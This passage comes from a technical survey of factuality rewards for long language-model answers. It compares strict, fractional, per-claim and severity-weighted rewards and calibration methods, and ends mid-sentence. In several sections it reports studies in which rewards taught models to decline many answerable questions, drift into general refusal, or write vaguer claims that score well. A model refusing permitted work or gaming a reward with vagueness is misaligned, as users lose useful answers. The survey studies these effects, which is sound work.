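$$r=0.5\,G+0.5\,C$$

On the DeepSeek model, this reward produced about the same share of fully supported answers as the all-grounded reward, 0.499, and raised coverage from 0.364 to 0.457. On Qwen3-4B, it produced a smaller share of fully supported answers than the all-grounded reward, 0.258 compared with 0.412.

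A short calculation suggests why the reward allows more errors when the model is unreliable to begin with. Suppose an answer is clean with probability $g$, and the model considers a claim that is true with probability $p$ and would cover one more required point if true. The claim adds $0.4p/r_t$ to the expected reward through coverage and costs $0.5\,g(1-p)$ through the all-grounded term. It is worth stating if

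$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{g\,r_t}{0.8}$$

With ten required points, the model should be at least 92% sure of a claim before adding it if the rest of the answer is 90% likely to be fully supported, but only 71% sure if the rest is 20% likely to be. Before training, about 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported, so adding another doubtful claim risked little reward. A claim that covers no point on the checklist is never worth any risk, which discourages filler.

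Only the reward with a small added relevance term improved both factual support and the scores on CL-bench and creative writing for both models. It weights the all-grounded term at 0.5, coverage at 0.4, and winning a comparison with the untrained model's answer at 0.1. Training on the checklist alone gave Qwen3-4B its highest scores on those two tests, but fewer than one in ten of its answers were fully supported. The tests may somewhat favour checklist training, because CL-bench uses checklists and the creative-writing judge may prefer longer texts. That would not explain why the all-grounded reward lowered both models' scores below their starting points.

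The combined rewards that Wang and colleagues call "soft" let an answer keep its credit for coverage when it contains an error, but they give no partial credit for factual support. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses the whole 0.5, just as an answer with ten does. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of rewarding the right content, but not whether rewarding the share of supported sentences would have worked better than the all-grounded term.

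### Why the studies disagree about usefulness

The two all-or-nothing rewards define errors differently. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, whereas Wang and colleagues tell their judge to label a factual sentence unsupported if no clear excerpt backs it. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a model answering a question that comes with a document can lose the whole reward for stating a true fact from memory, so repeating a few sentences from the document is much safer.

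The type of prompt matters for the same reason. For open questions, Wang and colleagues let the judge rely on its general knowledge, which makes the task more like Binary RAR's. On LongFact, the all-grounded reward raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers from 0.17 to 0.33, while coverage barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.27. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a strict reward can remove errors without making answers less useful. But the DeepSeek model's coverage on LongFact fell from 0.22 to about 0.14, so the type of prompt is only part of the explanation.

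The KL penalty may be another part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues saw brief, uninformative answers in one experiment with a weak penalty. Wang and colleagues list no KL weight among their training settings, and their learning rate was three times Chen and colleagues'. If their penalty was weak or absent, one would expect an all-or-nothing reward to produce the shrinking answers they saw.

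Finally, the studies measured usefulness differently. Chen and colleagues counted true claims and used judges to assess overall quality, but did not check whether answers contained the most important facts. A model that replaced a politician's main achievements with safer details could keep its number of true claims, and perhaps its AlpacaEval score, while losing points on a checklist of important facts. Binary RAR may therefore have reduced coverage too. Testing its trained models on such a checklist would show whether it did, without new training.

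### The missing experiment

Across these studies, researchers have tried each combination of the two main choices:

| What counts as an error | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported claim | VeriScore reward | All-grounded reward |
| Only a contradicted claim | Conflict-only VeriScore | Binary RAR |

But no two of these rewards differ only in whether they give partial credit. Conflict-only VeriScore shares Binary RAR's definition of an error but checks claims one by one. Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward differ in what counts as an error, how the verifier processes the answer and how much evidence it is given. In the second comparison, the VeriScore reward also included terms for detail and relevance. The all-grounded reward comes from a separate study that used its own judge and prompts and had no partial-credit version of that reward term.

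A clean experiment would check every claim once and calculate both rewards from the same verdicts. One model would train on the share of claims that pass, and the other on whether all of them pass. Repeating this with both definitions of an error would take four training runs for each starting model. If answers stayed useful in the two all-or-nothing runs, the cause would be the strict reward. If they stayed useful in the two runs that penalised only contradictions, the cause would be the lenient definition of an error.

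The precision reward and the all-or-nothing reward would need the same relevance term and the same score for an answer without claims. Each would also need to be tested at several KL weights, because equal weights don't constrain the models equally. With 30 claims per answer, each 90% likely to be true, the standard deviation is 0.055 for the precision reward and 0.20 for the all-or-nothing reward. Unless training divides each reward by its standard deviation, the same KL weight is almost four times as large relative to the variation in the precision reward as it is for the all-or-nothing reward. The fairest comparison would measure which model gives more useful answers when both have the same share of false claims.

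The prompts should call for answers of different lengths, since the strict (all-or-nothing) reward gives little training signal on long ones. The strict reward targets the share of answers with any false claim, while the partial-credit reward targets the average share of false claims, so the tests should report both. They should also use a checklist to measure coverage and a judge to rate overall quality.

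No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared strict and partial-credit rewards for long answers. The closest is the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, who trained a model with Meta's fractional reward, but none of their five methods uses an all-or-nothing reward for long answers. Such comparisons are also scarce in research on models that search for information to answer short questions. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), earlier training recipes used either an exact-match reward or one with partial credit, and the only comparison was a side experiment with a single run.

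The reproduction also shows that measurement choices could easily hide a difference between rewards. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Choosing $K$ from a different pool of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. Binary RAR's lead over the VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B was only 3.1 points, so detecting such a difference would require a fixed scoring setup and several training runs for each reward.

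## Criteria between no errors and a tolerated share of errors

A reward between the two extremes can allow a set number or share of false claims, subtract a fixed amount for each one, subtract more for serious errors, or score each claim separately. A biography with 27 true claims and three false ones gets a reward of 0 if the rule allows two false claims and 1 if it allows 10% of claims to be false. If each true claim adds 1 point and each false one subtracts 4, the biography gets 15 points.

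### A limit on the number of errors

Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, relax the FWER to the probability of at least $k$ false discoveries:

$$k\text{-FWER}=\Pr(V\ge k)$$

With $k=1$, the $k$-FWER is the ordinary FWER, and with $k=3$ it allows up to two errors. The corresponding reward is 1 for an answer with fewer than $k$ false claims and 0 otherwise.

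In hypothesis testing, this change raises the Bonferroni limit for each p-value from $\alpha/m$ to $k\alpha/m$. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most $k\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the chance of $k$ or more is at most $\alpha$. Lehmann and Romano extend Holm's method in a similar way. With $k=2$, their version makes four discoveries among the ten invented p-values, compared with three for Holm's method and six for Benjamini–Hochberg.

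In training, the main benefit is a stronger signal on long answers. When answers contain 30 claims that are each 90% likely to be true, only 4.2% of answers have no errors, but 41% have at most two. Allowing up to two errors raises the share of groups of eight answers that contain both successes and failures from 29% to 98%.

The allowance also absorbs some of the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a clean 30-claim answer passes 98% of the time, compared with 55% if no errors were allowed. The allowance would not help much with a verifier as strict as VeriScore, which wrongly rejects an estimated 32% of true claims. Only about one clean answer in a thousand would pass.

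The drawback is that a model can use the allowed errors for guesses. Lehmann and Romano note that a researcher could always reject the $k-1$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values, whatever the data, without exceeding the error limit. They call this "a little too optimistic". A model that is certain of all its other claims could likewise add two invented claims under $k=3$ and still get the full reward.

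If a passing answer also earns 1 point per claim, inventions can even raise the reward. After $n$ claims, adding another with probability $p$ of being true helps if

$$1-p<\frac{\Pr(V\le k-1)}{(n+1)\,\Pr(V=k-1)}$$

With $k=3$ and ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the right-hand side is about 22, so the model gains even by adding a claim that is certainly false. With 100 such claims, the right-hand side is 0.049, so the model must be about 95% sure of a new claim to gain by adding it. Under the strict version, with $k=1$, it must be 91% sure after ten claims and 99% sure after 100.

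### A limit on the share of errors

A fixed allowance gets stricter as answers get longer. Two errors are 20% of a 10-claim answer but 2% of a 100-claim answer. Lehmann and Romano therefore also consider a limit on the false discovery proportion. The procedure has to keep the chance of exceeding a share $\gamma$ below $\alpha$:

$$\Pr(\text{FDP}>\gamma)\le\alpha$$

The corresponding reward is 1 if at most a share $\gamma$ of the answer's claims are false, and 0 otherwise. As *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) points out, the number of errors allowed rises with the number of discoveries (here, claims). With $\gamma$ at 10%, an answer may contain one false claim if it makes at least ten claims, and two if it makes at least twenty.

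For short answers, a share limit is the same as the all-or-nothing rule. It also rewards padding. With a 10% limit, for example, an answer with eight true claims and one false one fails, but it passes if the model adds one true filler claim.

This table gives the chance that an answer passes each limit if errors are independent.

| Accuracy per claim | Number of claims | At most two false | At most 10% false |
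|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 68% | 38% |
| 80% | 100 | 7 in 100 million | 0.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 93% | 74% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.2% | 58% |
| 95% | 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 95% | 100 | 12% | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, a longer answer is much less likely to stay within a limit of two errors but more likely to stay within a 10% limit. In an answer with 100 claims, the 10% limit allows ten false ones, which may be too many for a reader who relies on the whole answer.

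The share of false claims in a long answer is usually close to the model's average error rate. Nearly all 100-claim answers therefore pass if the model is well above the accuracy the limit requires, and nearly all fail if it is well below. At 90% accuracy, 99% of groups of eight answers are informative, compared with only 9% at 95% accuracy and 5% at 80%. A developer using this reward would have to set the limit near the model's current error rate and lower it as the model improves.

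Limiting how many answers exceed a given share of false claims also limits the FDR, though loosely. Lehmann and Romano show that if at most a fraction $\alpha$ of answers have a share of false claims above $\gamma$, the FDR is at most $\alpha(1-\gamma)+\gamma$. For example, if no more than 5% of answers have over 10% false claims, the FDR is at most 14.5%.

A reward can avoid the sharp cutoff by falling gradually. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows each caption some uncertain phrases without penalty. This allowance grows with the caption's length and is one to three phrases for captions of 150 to 300 words. Each phrase above the allowance multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, so two extra phrases leave 82% of the reward and five leave 61%.

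A factuality reward could treat false claims in the same way. With a 10% limit on false claims, a 30-claim biography with five false claims would keep 82% of its reward, and one with 12 would keep 41%. The model could still learn from a group in which every answer exceeds the limit.

### A fixed charge in practice

A fixed penalty per false claim applies the same standard to each claim in short and long answers. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025) trained models with this kind of reward in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*. A true claim adds 1 to the reward, a false one subtracts $\lambda$, and declining to answer gives a reward of 0. They chose $\lambda$ so that an answer's reward is above 0 only if its accuracy is above a target. The target was 50% in the main experiments, so a false claim subtracted 1.

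Piché and colleagues train the model without outside evidence. The model writes 16 answers to a request, splits them into claims, and estimates how likely each claim is to be true from its agreement with the other answers. It then writes new answers from a prompt that contains the likely claims. After three rounds, they add a refusal to the pool of answers and score them all with the reward. They then train the model on the scored answers with several methods, including DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

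They compared this with models trained on answers selected for average accuracy. The table shows Llama 2 7B's results on biographies of up to four sentences. The numbers of true and false claims were calculated from the reported totals and rewards, and a refusal counts as zero claims.

| Training | Accuracy | True claims per request | False claims per request | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
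| None | 45% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 1% |
| Average accuracy, DPO | 81% | 3.8 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Average accuracy, RLOO | 91% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 85% |
| Fixed charge, DPO | 86% | 5.4 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Fixed charge, RLOO | 91% | 6.8 | 0.6 | 50% |

With RLOO, both rewards led to 91% accuracy, but the model trained with the fixed penalty made four times as many true claims. Part of the difference may come from the search, because the accuracy baseline generated its 48 answers in a single round. Mistral 7B, the other model trained, lost more of its true claims. With the fixed penalty and RLOO, they fell from 4.1 to 2.9 per request, while its false claims fell from 9.2 to 0.4.

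Llama 2 made more true claims after training even though it declined half the requests, probably because its claims became vaguer. When Llama 2 70B rated how specific the biographies were, the untrained model's scored about 6 and the RLOO model's scored less than 3. Mistral's claims about historical events also tended to become vaguer. Before training, it wrote that the Battle of Delaware Bay took place on 29–30 May 1652 in the Anglo-Dutch Wars. After training with DPO, it wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War.

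A fixed penalty per error doesn't discourage adding safe generalities, because it controls how sure the model must be of a claim but not how much the claim tells the reader. It also favours longer answers. If each correct claim earns 1 point and each error loses 4, a 10-claim answer with one error scores 5 and a 100-claim answer with ten errors scores 50. Ten safe generalities would add 10 points to either. Dividing by the number of claims removes the advantage of length, but the reward becomes $(1+\lambda)P-\lambda$, where $P$ is precision and $\lambda$ is the penalty, and this ranks answers exactly as precision does.

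Piché and colleagues also varied the target accuracy in the search procedure. These are the results for Llama 2 7B's biographies, with the last two columns calculated from the reported averages.

| Target accuracy | Charge per false claim | Requests declined | Accuracy | True claims per request | False claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1% | 61% | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 9% | 69% | 9.4 | 4.2 |
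| 50% | 1 | 28% | 78% | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 60% | 87% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 78% | 85% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Raising the target from 10% to 30% removed almost two false claims per request and only 0.2 true ones, while raising it from 70% to 80% removed 0.3 false claims and 2.0 true ones. About 88% of the claims removed in the second case were true, compared with the 70% to 80% expected from a model with accurate confidence. Piché and colleagues found that Llama 2's confidence was poorly calibrated for targets above 70%. A high penalty for false claims can therefore remove many more true claims than the formula predicts.

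Liu and Wang calibrated Llama-3.1-8B before applying a penalty per claim. They trained it first to list its claims with a confidence score for each, then to match those scores to how often the claims were true, and finally to maximize the reward of 1 per true claim minus 0.6 per claim. At test time, a filter dropped every claim with a score below 0.8. The accuracy of biographies rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the Meta method.

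Little of this gain came from the penalty. On biographies, the calibration stage raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%, and the stage with the penalty then raised it to 65.9%. That last stage added 0.4 and 1.9 points on two other benchmarks. The comparison with the Meta method is also imperfect, because Liu and Wang checked the claims their own model had listed but used an extractor to find the claims in the other models' answers.

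They also tried penalties from 0 to 1 for each claim, true or false, and 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall. At 1.0 the model became overly cautious and recall fell, as expected, since a true claim then adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts 1.

*TruthRL* (2025) applies a fixed penalty to the whole answer instead. A correct answer scores 1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and an incorrect answer −1, so the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This works for short questions. If a single false claim made a long answer incorrect, a model whose claims are each 90% likely to be true would have a negative expected score on any answer with seven or more claims.

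### Heavier charges for serious errors

All these rules treat a wrong award date and a wrong drug dose alike. A developer could instead set a separate penalty for each type of error. A penalty of 1 for a wrong award date would set the confidence threshold for award dates at 50%, and a penalty of 99 for a wrong dose would set the threshold for doses at 99%.

Another option is to be strict only about serious errors, giving a reward of 0 to an answer that contains one and a reward equal to precision otherwise. Suppose an answer about a drug has two doses that are each 99% likely to be right and 28 less important claims that are each 95% likely to be true. The answer has a 23% chance of containing no false claims, but a 98% chance of getting both doses right. Most such answers would therefore get some reward, but one with a wrong dose would still get 0.

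Someone has to set the severity weights. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The verifier would also have to judge how serious each error is, which adds another source of mistakes. Apparently no one had published a training experiment with severity weights for long factual answers by early December 2026, so it is unclear how well models would learn from such weights.

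### Credit for single claims and sentences

Even with severity weights, a reward for the whole answer doesn't show the model which claims were wrong. FactAlign (2024) added feedback on individual sentences. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, training uses stored answers labeled desirable or undesirable. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's own average. A second term in the training objective applies the same kind of label to each sentence.

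The evidence for FactAlign is weak. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the released model scores 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model. But when they trained the smaller Gemma 2B themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original paper reported a rise of 24.8. They had left out the general-purpose training data. The original paper had also found a small drop without those data, so sentence-level feedback alone doesn't explain the gain.

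Sentences are also a coarse unit, since one sentence can name the right founder but give the wrong year. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the words that state each claim. GPT-4o extracts the claims from the model's reasoning and marks the tokens each one came from. A verifier then assigns each claim a score $r$ from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported).

The method also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the claim again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not rest on that evidence, and the claim gets a low weight $w$. The advantage for the claim's tokens is then

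$$\bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer. Take a below-average answer with $A=-0.5$ and a well-supported claim in it with $r=0.9$. If $w=0.8$, the claim's tokens get an advantage of 0.26, so training makes the true claim more likely although the rest of the answer becomes less likely. If $w=0.2$, they get −0.31. In training, the sign changed for about 11% of claims.

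Finer credit helped a little. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 across four tests of factual accuracy with the full method, 24.4 when Xie and colleagues spread the credit evenly over each sentence, and 23.2 with ordinary GRPO on the same data. All four tests use short answers, so the benefit for long ones is unknown. It could be larger, because a long answer is more likely to mix true and false claims.

Credit for single claims also can't encourage the model to include a claim it omitted, because an omitted claim has no tokens to credit. Only the reward for the whole answer can do that. A mistake may also begin before the words that state the false claim. Once a model has written "She was born on", it has to name a date, and lowering the probability of one wrong date may only make the model write a different wrong date.

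### When errors cluster

How much these criteria differ depends on whether errors cluster in the same answers. Suppose two models write biographies that each contain 30 claims. The first describes the wrong person in 10% of its biographies, so every claim in those is false, and makes no errors in the rest. The second makes independent errors in 10% of its claims.

| Measure | Wrong person in 10% of answers | Independent errors |
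|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 10% | 10% |
| Answers with no false claim | 90% | 4.2% |
| Answers with at most two false claims | 90% | 41% |
| Answers with at most 10% false claims | 90% | 65% |
| Answers at least half false | 10% | 4 in 100 million |

Both models have a precision of 0.9, and with a fixed penalty of 4 both average 15 points per answer, so neither criterion distinguishes them. The all-or-nothing reward scores the first model much higher, even though one in ten of its answers is useless or worse.

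For the first model, allowing two errors makes no difference, because no answer has just one or two. A developer can therefore check how errors are distributed across answers before relaxing the strict reward. An allowance makes many more answers eligible for the reward if errors are scattered, but few if they mostly come in large clusters.

Real models are likely to fall in between. If a model describes the wrong person 5% of the time and makes independent errors in 5.3% of its other claims, its FDR is still 10%, and about 19% of its answers have no errors.

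Clustered errors also affect how many facts the model should state. Suppose the model is 90% sure it has the right person and, if it does, is certain of 30 facts about that person. Under the all-or-nothing reward, stating all 30 is no riskier than stating one. With a penalty of 4 for each false claim, it should also state all 30, because each is 90% likely to be true. With a penalty above 9, it should state none.

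Developers' reports can leave unclear how errors are distributed across responses. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the percentage of incorrect claims fell by 65% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and the percentage of responses with a major incorrect claim fell by 78%. The larger fall could mean that errors became less serious or more concentrated in a few responses, or that responses made fewer claims. Reporting the percentage of responses with any incorrect claim and the average number of claims per response would help separate these explanations.

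### Matching the criterion to the use

In the clearest cases, the choice of criterion depends on whether one wrong result is likely to spoil the overall conclusion, which is the test Benjamini and Hochberg use. In other cases, it depends on who checks the answer and how.

| Use | What one false claim does | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or dosing instructions | Makes the whole answer unsafe to use | No false claims |
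| A draft that an editor will check | Takes time to find and correct | A limit on the number of errors |
| A reading list | Wastes one search | A limit on the share of errors |
| A reference answer from which people quote single facts | Misleads whoever quotes it | A fixed charge per false claim |
| Patient information with doses and background | Depends on the claim | Heavier charges for serious errors |

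Dosing instructions with ten steps, each 99% likely to be right, contain an error about 10% of the time. Each step would have to be 99.9% likely to be right to bring that down to 1%. A rule that allows no errors should also count a missing step as an error, or the model could earn the reward by leaving out steps it was unsure of.

A reading list is different because omissions can do more harm than errors. If a model has 20 titles that are each 90% likely to exist, the full list gives the reader, on average, 18 real books and two fruitless searches. The all-or-nothing reward would encourage the model to name only one title.

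The reason to limit the number of errors in a draft is that an editor has limited time. An editor who can correct five errors in an afternoon can do so whether the draft has 20 claims or 100, but couldn't correct 10% of the claims in a very long draft. The limit doesn't account for the time spent finding the errors, which increases with the length of the draft.

The same model usually has to serve all these uses. One solution is to state a confidence target in the prompt, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes for tests. Some exams likewise announce their penalty for wrong answers. The target may then be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows the rule, and a single model can be best at every target. The paper recommends adding such targets to mainstream benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

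He and colleagues trained a single model that adjusted to different targets on short questions, though not fully. It was not obvious beforehand that one model could learn to do this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Its training method, as He and colleagues describe it, produces a separate model for each penalty.

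For long answers, the target could apply to each claim, but prompts with high targets would then dominate training because their penalties are much larger. A 90% target implies a penalty of 9 per false claim, so an answer with 30 false claims would lose 270 points, compared with 3.3 at a 10% target. To reduce this gap, He et al. multiply all rewards by $(1-t)^b$, where $t$ is the target and $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At $b=1$, the same answer would lose 27 points at the 90% target and 3 at the 10% target, and the confidence required for each claim would not change.

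## What each reward teaches a model to do when it is unsure

A confidence target sets how confident a model must be before it states a claim, but doesn't specify what the model should write when it is less confident. Suppose a model writing a short biography assigns a 60% probability to the person having been born on 12 March 1874. It can drop the claim, write only that the person was born in the 1870s, hedge by writing "possibly on 12 March 1874", refuse to write the biography, or state the date as a fact.

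### One doubtful birth date

The table gives the expected reward for each response, assuming that the biography has nine other claims, each 95% likely to be true, that errors are independent, and that the model is 99% sure of the decade.

| Response | All-or-nothing | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the date | 0.630 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Write "in the 1870s" | 0.624 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Hedge, if the scorer ignores the hedge | 0.378 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
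| Hedge, if the scorer counts the date only when it is right | 0.630 | 0.953 | 0.933 |
| Refuse the whole question | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| State the date | 0.378 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

The decade scores higher than the exact date under all three rewards. The exact date implies the decade, so the decade is at least as likely to be true, and each counts as one claim. The same holds for any claim and a vaguer version of it, because none of these rewards measures how informative a claim is.

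Under F1@10, giving the exact date is better than leaving it out, because its 60% chance of being correct is more than half the current score of 0.9. Under the other two rewards, the model should leave it out.

The rewards differ most on refusals. If an answer with no claims counts as error-free, a refusal scores 1 under the all-or-nothing reward, while the best biography scores 0.63. Under F1@K, a refusal scores 0. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to abstain from questions it was likely to get wrong, its average F1@K on long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

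A hedge's score depends on how the scorer interprets it. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same instructions to extract claims for their VeriScore reward and for their final test. Under these instructions, the extractor should turn "may be" or "might be" into a claim if documentation or reputable reports support it, and skip possibilities that nobody has reported. The extractor sees no evidence, so it has to judge this from memory. If it judges correctly, a hedged date counts only when it is right, as in the fourth row. Binary RAR's verifier has no instructions about hedges, so when a web page gives another date, it could treat "possibly on 12 March" as an error or accept it.

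### What Binary RAR's refusals show

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same full reward of 1 as a correct answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the effect on short questions from PopQA, which asks about more and less famous subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in percent. The shares of correct answers, and the shares of questions declined before training, are calculated from the other reported figures.

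| Outcome | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Declined | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 60.9 |

The model was more likely to decline questions it would have answered wrongly. Its accuracy on attempted PopQA questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, whereas random refusals would have left it about the same. Correct answers fell by 2.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 44.4.

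The team also tested the model with prompts that required an answer. Its accuracy barely changed with training, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, so training hadn't erased what the model knew. This result alone isn't evidence of calibration, since a model that declined at random would pass the same test. But combining it with the result from when the model could decline gives an estimate of its accuracy on the PopQA questions it declined. If the model gave the same answers under both prompts to the questions it didn't decline, only about 5% of its guesses on the declined ones were right.

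This is good evidence that the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues call the abstention calibrated, but calibration would also require the model to decline when its confidence falls below a sensible threshold, and the reward doesn't define one. If "I don't know" always earns 1, the model should never attempt a question unless it is certain, yet 60% of its attempted answers on PopQA were wrong. The KL penalty and the length of training probably determined how often it declined.

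Longer training might have produced much more silence. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay $r$ for a correct answer and $b$ for "I don't know". If a model's answers are correct with probability $p$ before training, their rule predicts that it will keep answering if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

One of their tests used grade-school mathematics and a model that got 70% of its answers right. A run counted as collapsed if the model answered at most 20% of problems. No run with a ratio above the threshold collapsed, but every run did when the ratio was low enough. A collapsed model must therefore decline many problems that it could solve. Binary RAR gives the same reward for both responses, so its ratio is $p$, which is always below 1. The comparison is loose because Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and doing so moves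 the threshold.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows selective refusal turning into general refusal. Its experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model on medical questions with three rewards for "I don't know". The last column is calculated.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Declined | Correct | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
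| −0.5 | 3% | 39% | 40% |
| −0.25 | 21% | 39% | 49% |
| 0 | 73% | 13% | 48% |

The first increase in the reward removed only wrong answers. The second removed as many right answers as wrong ones, and accuracy on attempted questions stopped improving.

Refusals also depend on the prompt. Chen, Asai and colleagues told their model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with such an instruction in half of the prompts. When they tested it without the instruction, it recognised none of the unanswerable questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a related finding that instructing models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. The 55.2% may therefore be a poor guide to what Binary RAR's model does when a user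 asks a question without such an instruction.

Like the all-or-nothing reward, the VeriScore reward can teach a model to abstain. It cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA from 71.2% to 43.6%. The model's accuracy when it had to answer was about 20% before and after training, so it must have declined roughly a third of the questions.

On long answers, refusals can make a strict reward look better than it is. Wang, Yang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward with small penalties for bad formatting and thin answers, and no KL penalty. Their judge doesn't check disclaimers, so a refusal passes as clean. After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses to biography requests that passed rose from 5% to 44%, but the model refused about 30% of the requests. If all those refusals passed, about 14% of requests led to a clean biography, which is still an improvement on 5% but a much smaller one.

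Refusing is also easier to learn than answering correctly. In the team's training run on short questions with another model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, but accuracy rose clearly only after this decline levelled off. A developer who stops training early may therefore get most of the reduction in wrong answers but little of the gain in accuracy.

### How well the evidence supports vagueness

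Both Chen teams report that fractional rewards led to generic statements. They measured a drop in answer quality, but their evidence that generic statements caused it comes from reading examples. Chen, Asai and colleagues show one pair of answers in which the model trained with the VeriScore reward wrote more superficially than the model trained with Binary RAR. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the generic statements by reading answers after the win rate had dropped. Neither team counted such statements, and a judge could also have marked the answers down for poor structure or missing facts.

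Piché and colleagues measured vagueness most directly. They found that specificity ratings dropped with a different reward, which applies a fixed penalty for each false claim. Like the three rewards in the table, that reward scores "in the 1870s" at least as highly as the exact date.

In theory, the all-or-nothing reward encourages vagueness more strongly than precision does. Replacing the doubtful date with the decade raises the expected reward by 0.246 under the all-or-nothing reward and by 0.039 under precision. Precision also rewards adding safe generalities about other things, which bring no gain under the all-or-nothing reward. A fractional reward may therefore lead a model to add filler claims without making its specific claims vaguer.

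Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the two rewards directly in an appendix by replacing their all-or-nothing term with the share of supported claims. The fractional version was slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims and had little advantage in the share of clean answers. They show the results as curves without exact figures, and they did not measure vagueness. Counting the exact dates, numbers and names in both models' saved answers would be an easy way to measure it.

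### Training confidence separately from the choice of claims

Under all these rewards, the model has to choose its words based on how sure it is, without stating its confidence. Two methods from 2026 make the model state its confidence first, then use that confidence to decide what goes into the answer.

One is CURE, which Liu and Wang published in April and which charges 0.6 for every claim, true or false. The model reasons about how sure it is before it lists its claims and their confidence scores. Training has three stages:

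1. Supervised examples teach the format, and a first round of reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
2. The model writes four outputs per prompt. A larger model takes the one with the worst confidence scores and corrects the scores and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. The two versions make the same claims, so the model learns only about confidence.
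3. GRPO trains the model on the reward with the 0.6 charge. The update applies only to the words that state claims and skips those that express confidence, so the reward can't directly push the scores up.

After training, the model writes its answer from the claims that pass the filter at 0.8 and prints each score beside its claim. It would drop a birth date scored at 0.6 but keep "in the 1870s" at 0.99, if it had listed that claim too. One of the examples used to create the training data covers the shooting of strikers in Chicago the day before the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It scores "two demonstrators were killed" at 0.4 and "several" at 0.95, and only "several" appears in the answer.

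On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to cause false claims, CURE's accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for the Meta method. CURE also scored a true claim above a false one 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model and 50% for guessing. This improvement helps with filtering, but in the remaining third of pairs the false claim still scores at least as high as the true one.

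On biographies, this chance was 69% for the original model, whose confidence Liu and Wang calculated from its word probabilities, and 68% for CURE. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.12 to 0.19. CURE's large gain in accuracy on biographies therefore doesn't show that the model became better at judging its own claims. The model did learn to state its confidence, which the filter needs.

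Liu and Wang also tried to train confidence and accuracy together with one GRPO reward. The model became overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. They say this happened because, as more claims become true, high scores are usually right, and because GRPO compares whole answers whose claims differ, so differences in accuracy obscure differences in calibration.

*Only Say What You Know* introduced Calibration-Aware Generation in May. This method labels steps of the model's hidden reasoning instead of claims. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of them is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, and softens or omits the rest. The model trains on 5,000 such examples to produce both the labels and the cautious answer. In an optional second stage, a larger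 trained model guides smaller ones word by word.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages on five sets of questions, in percent.

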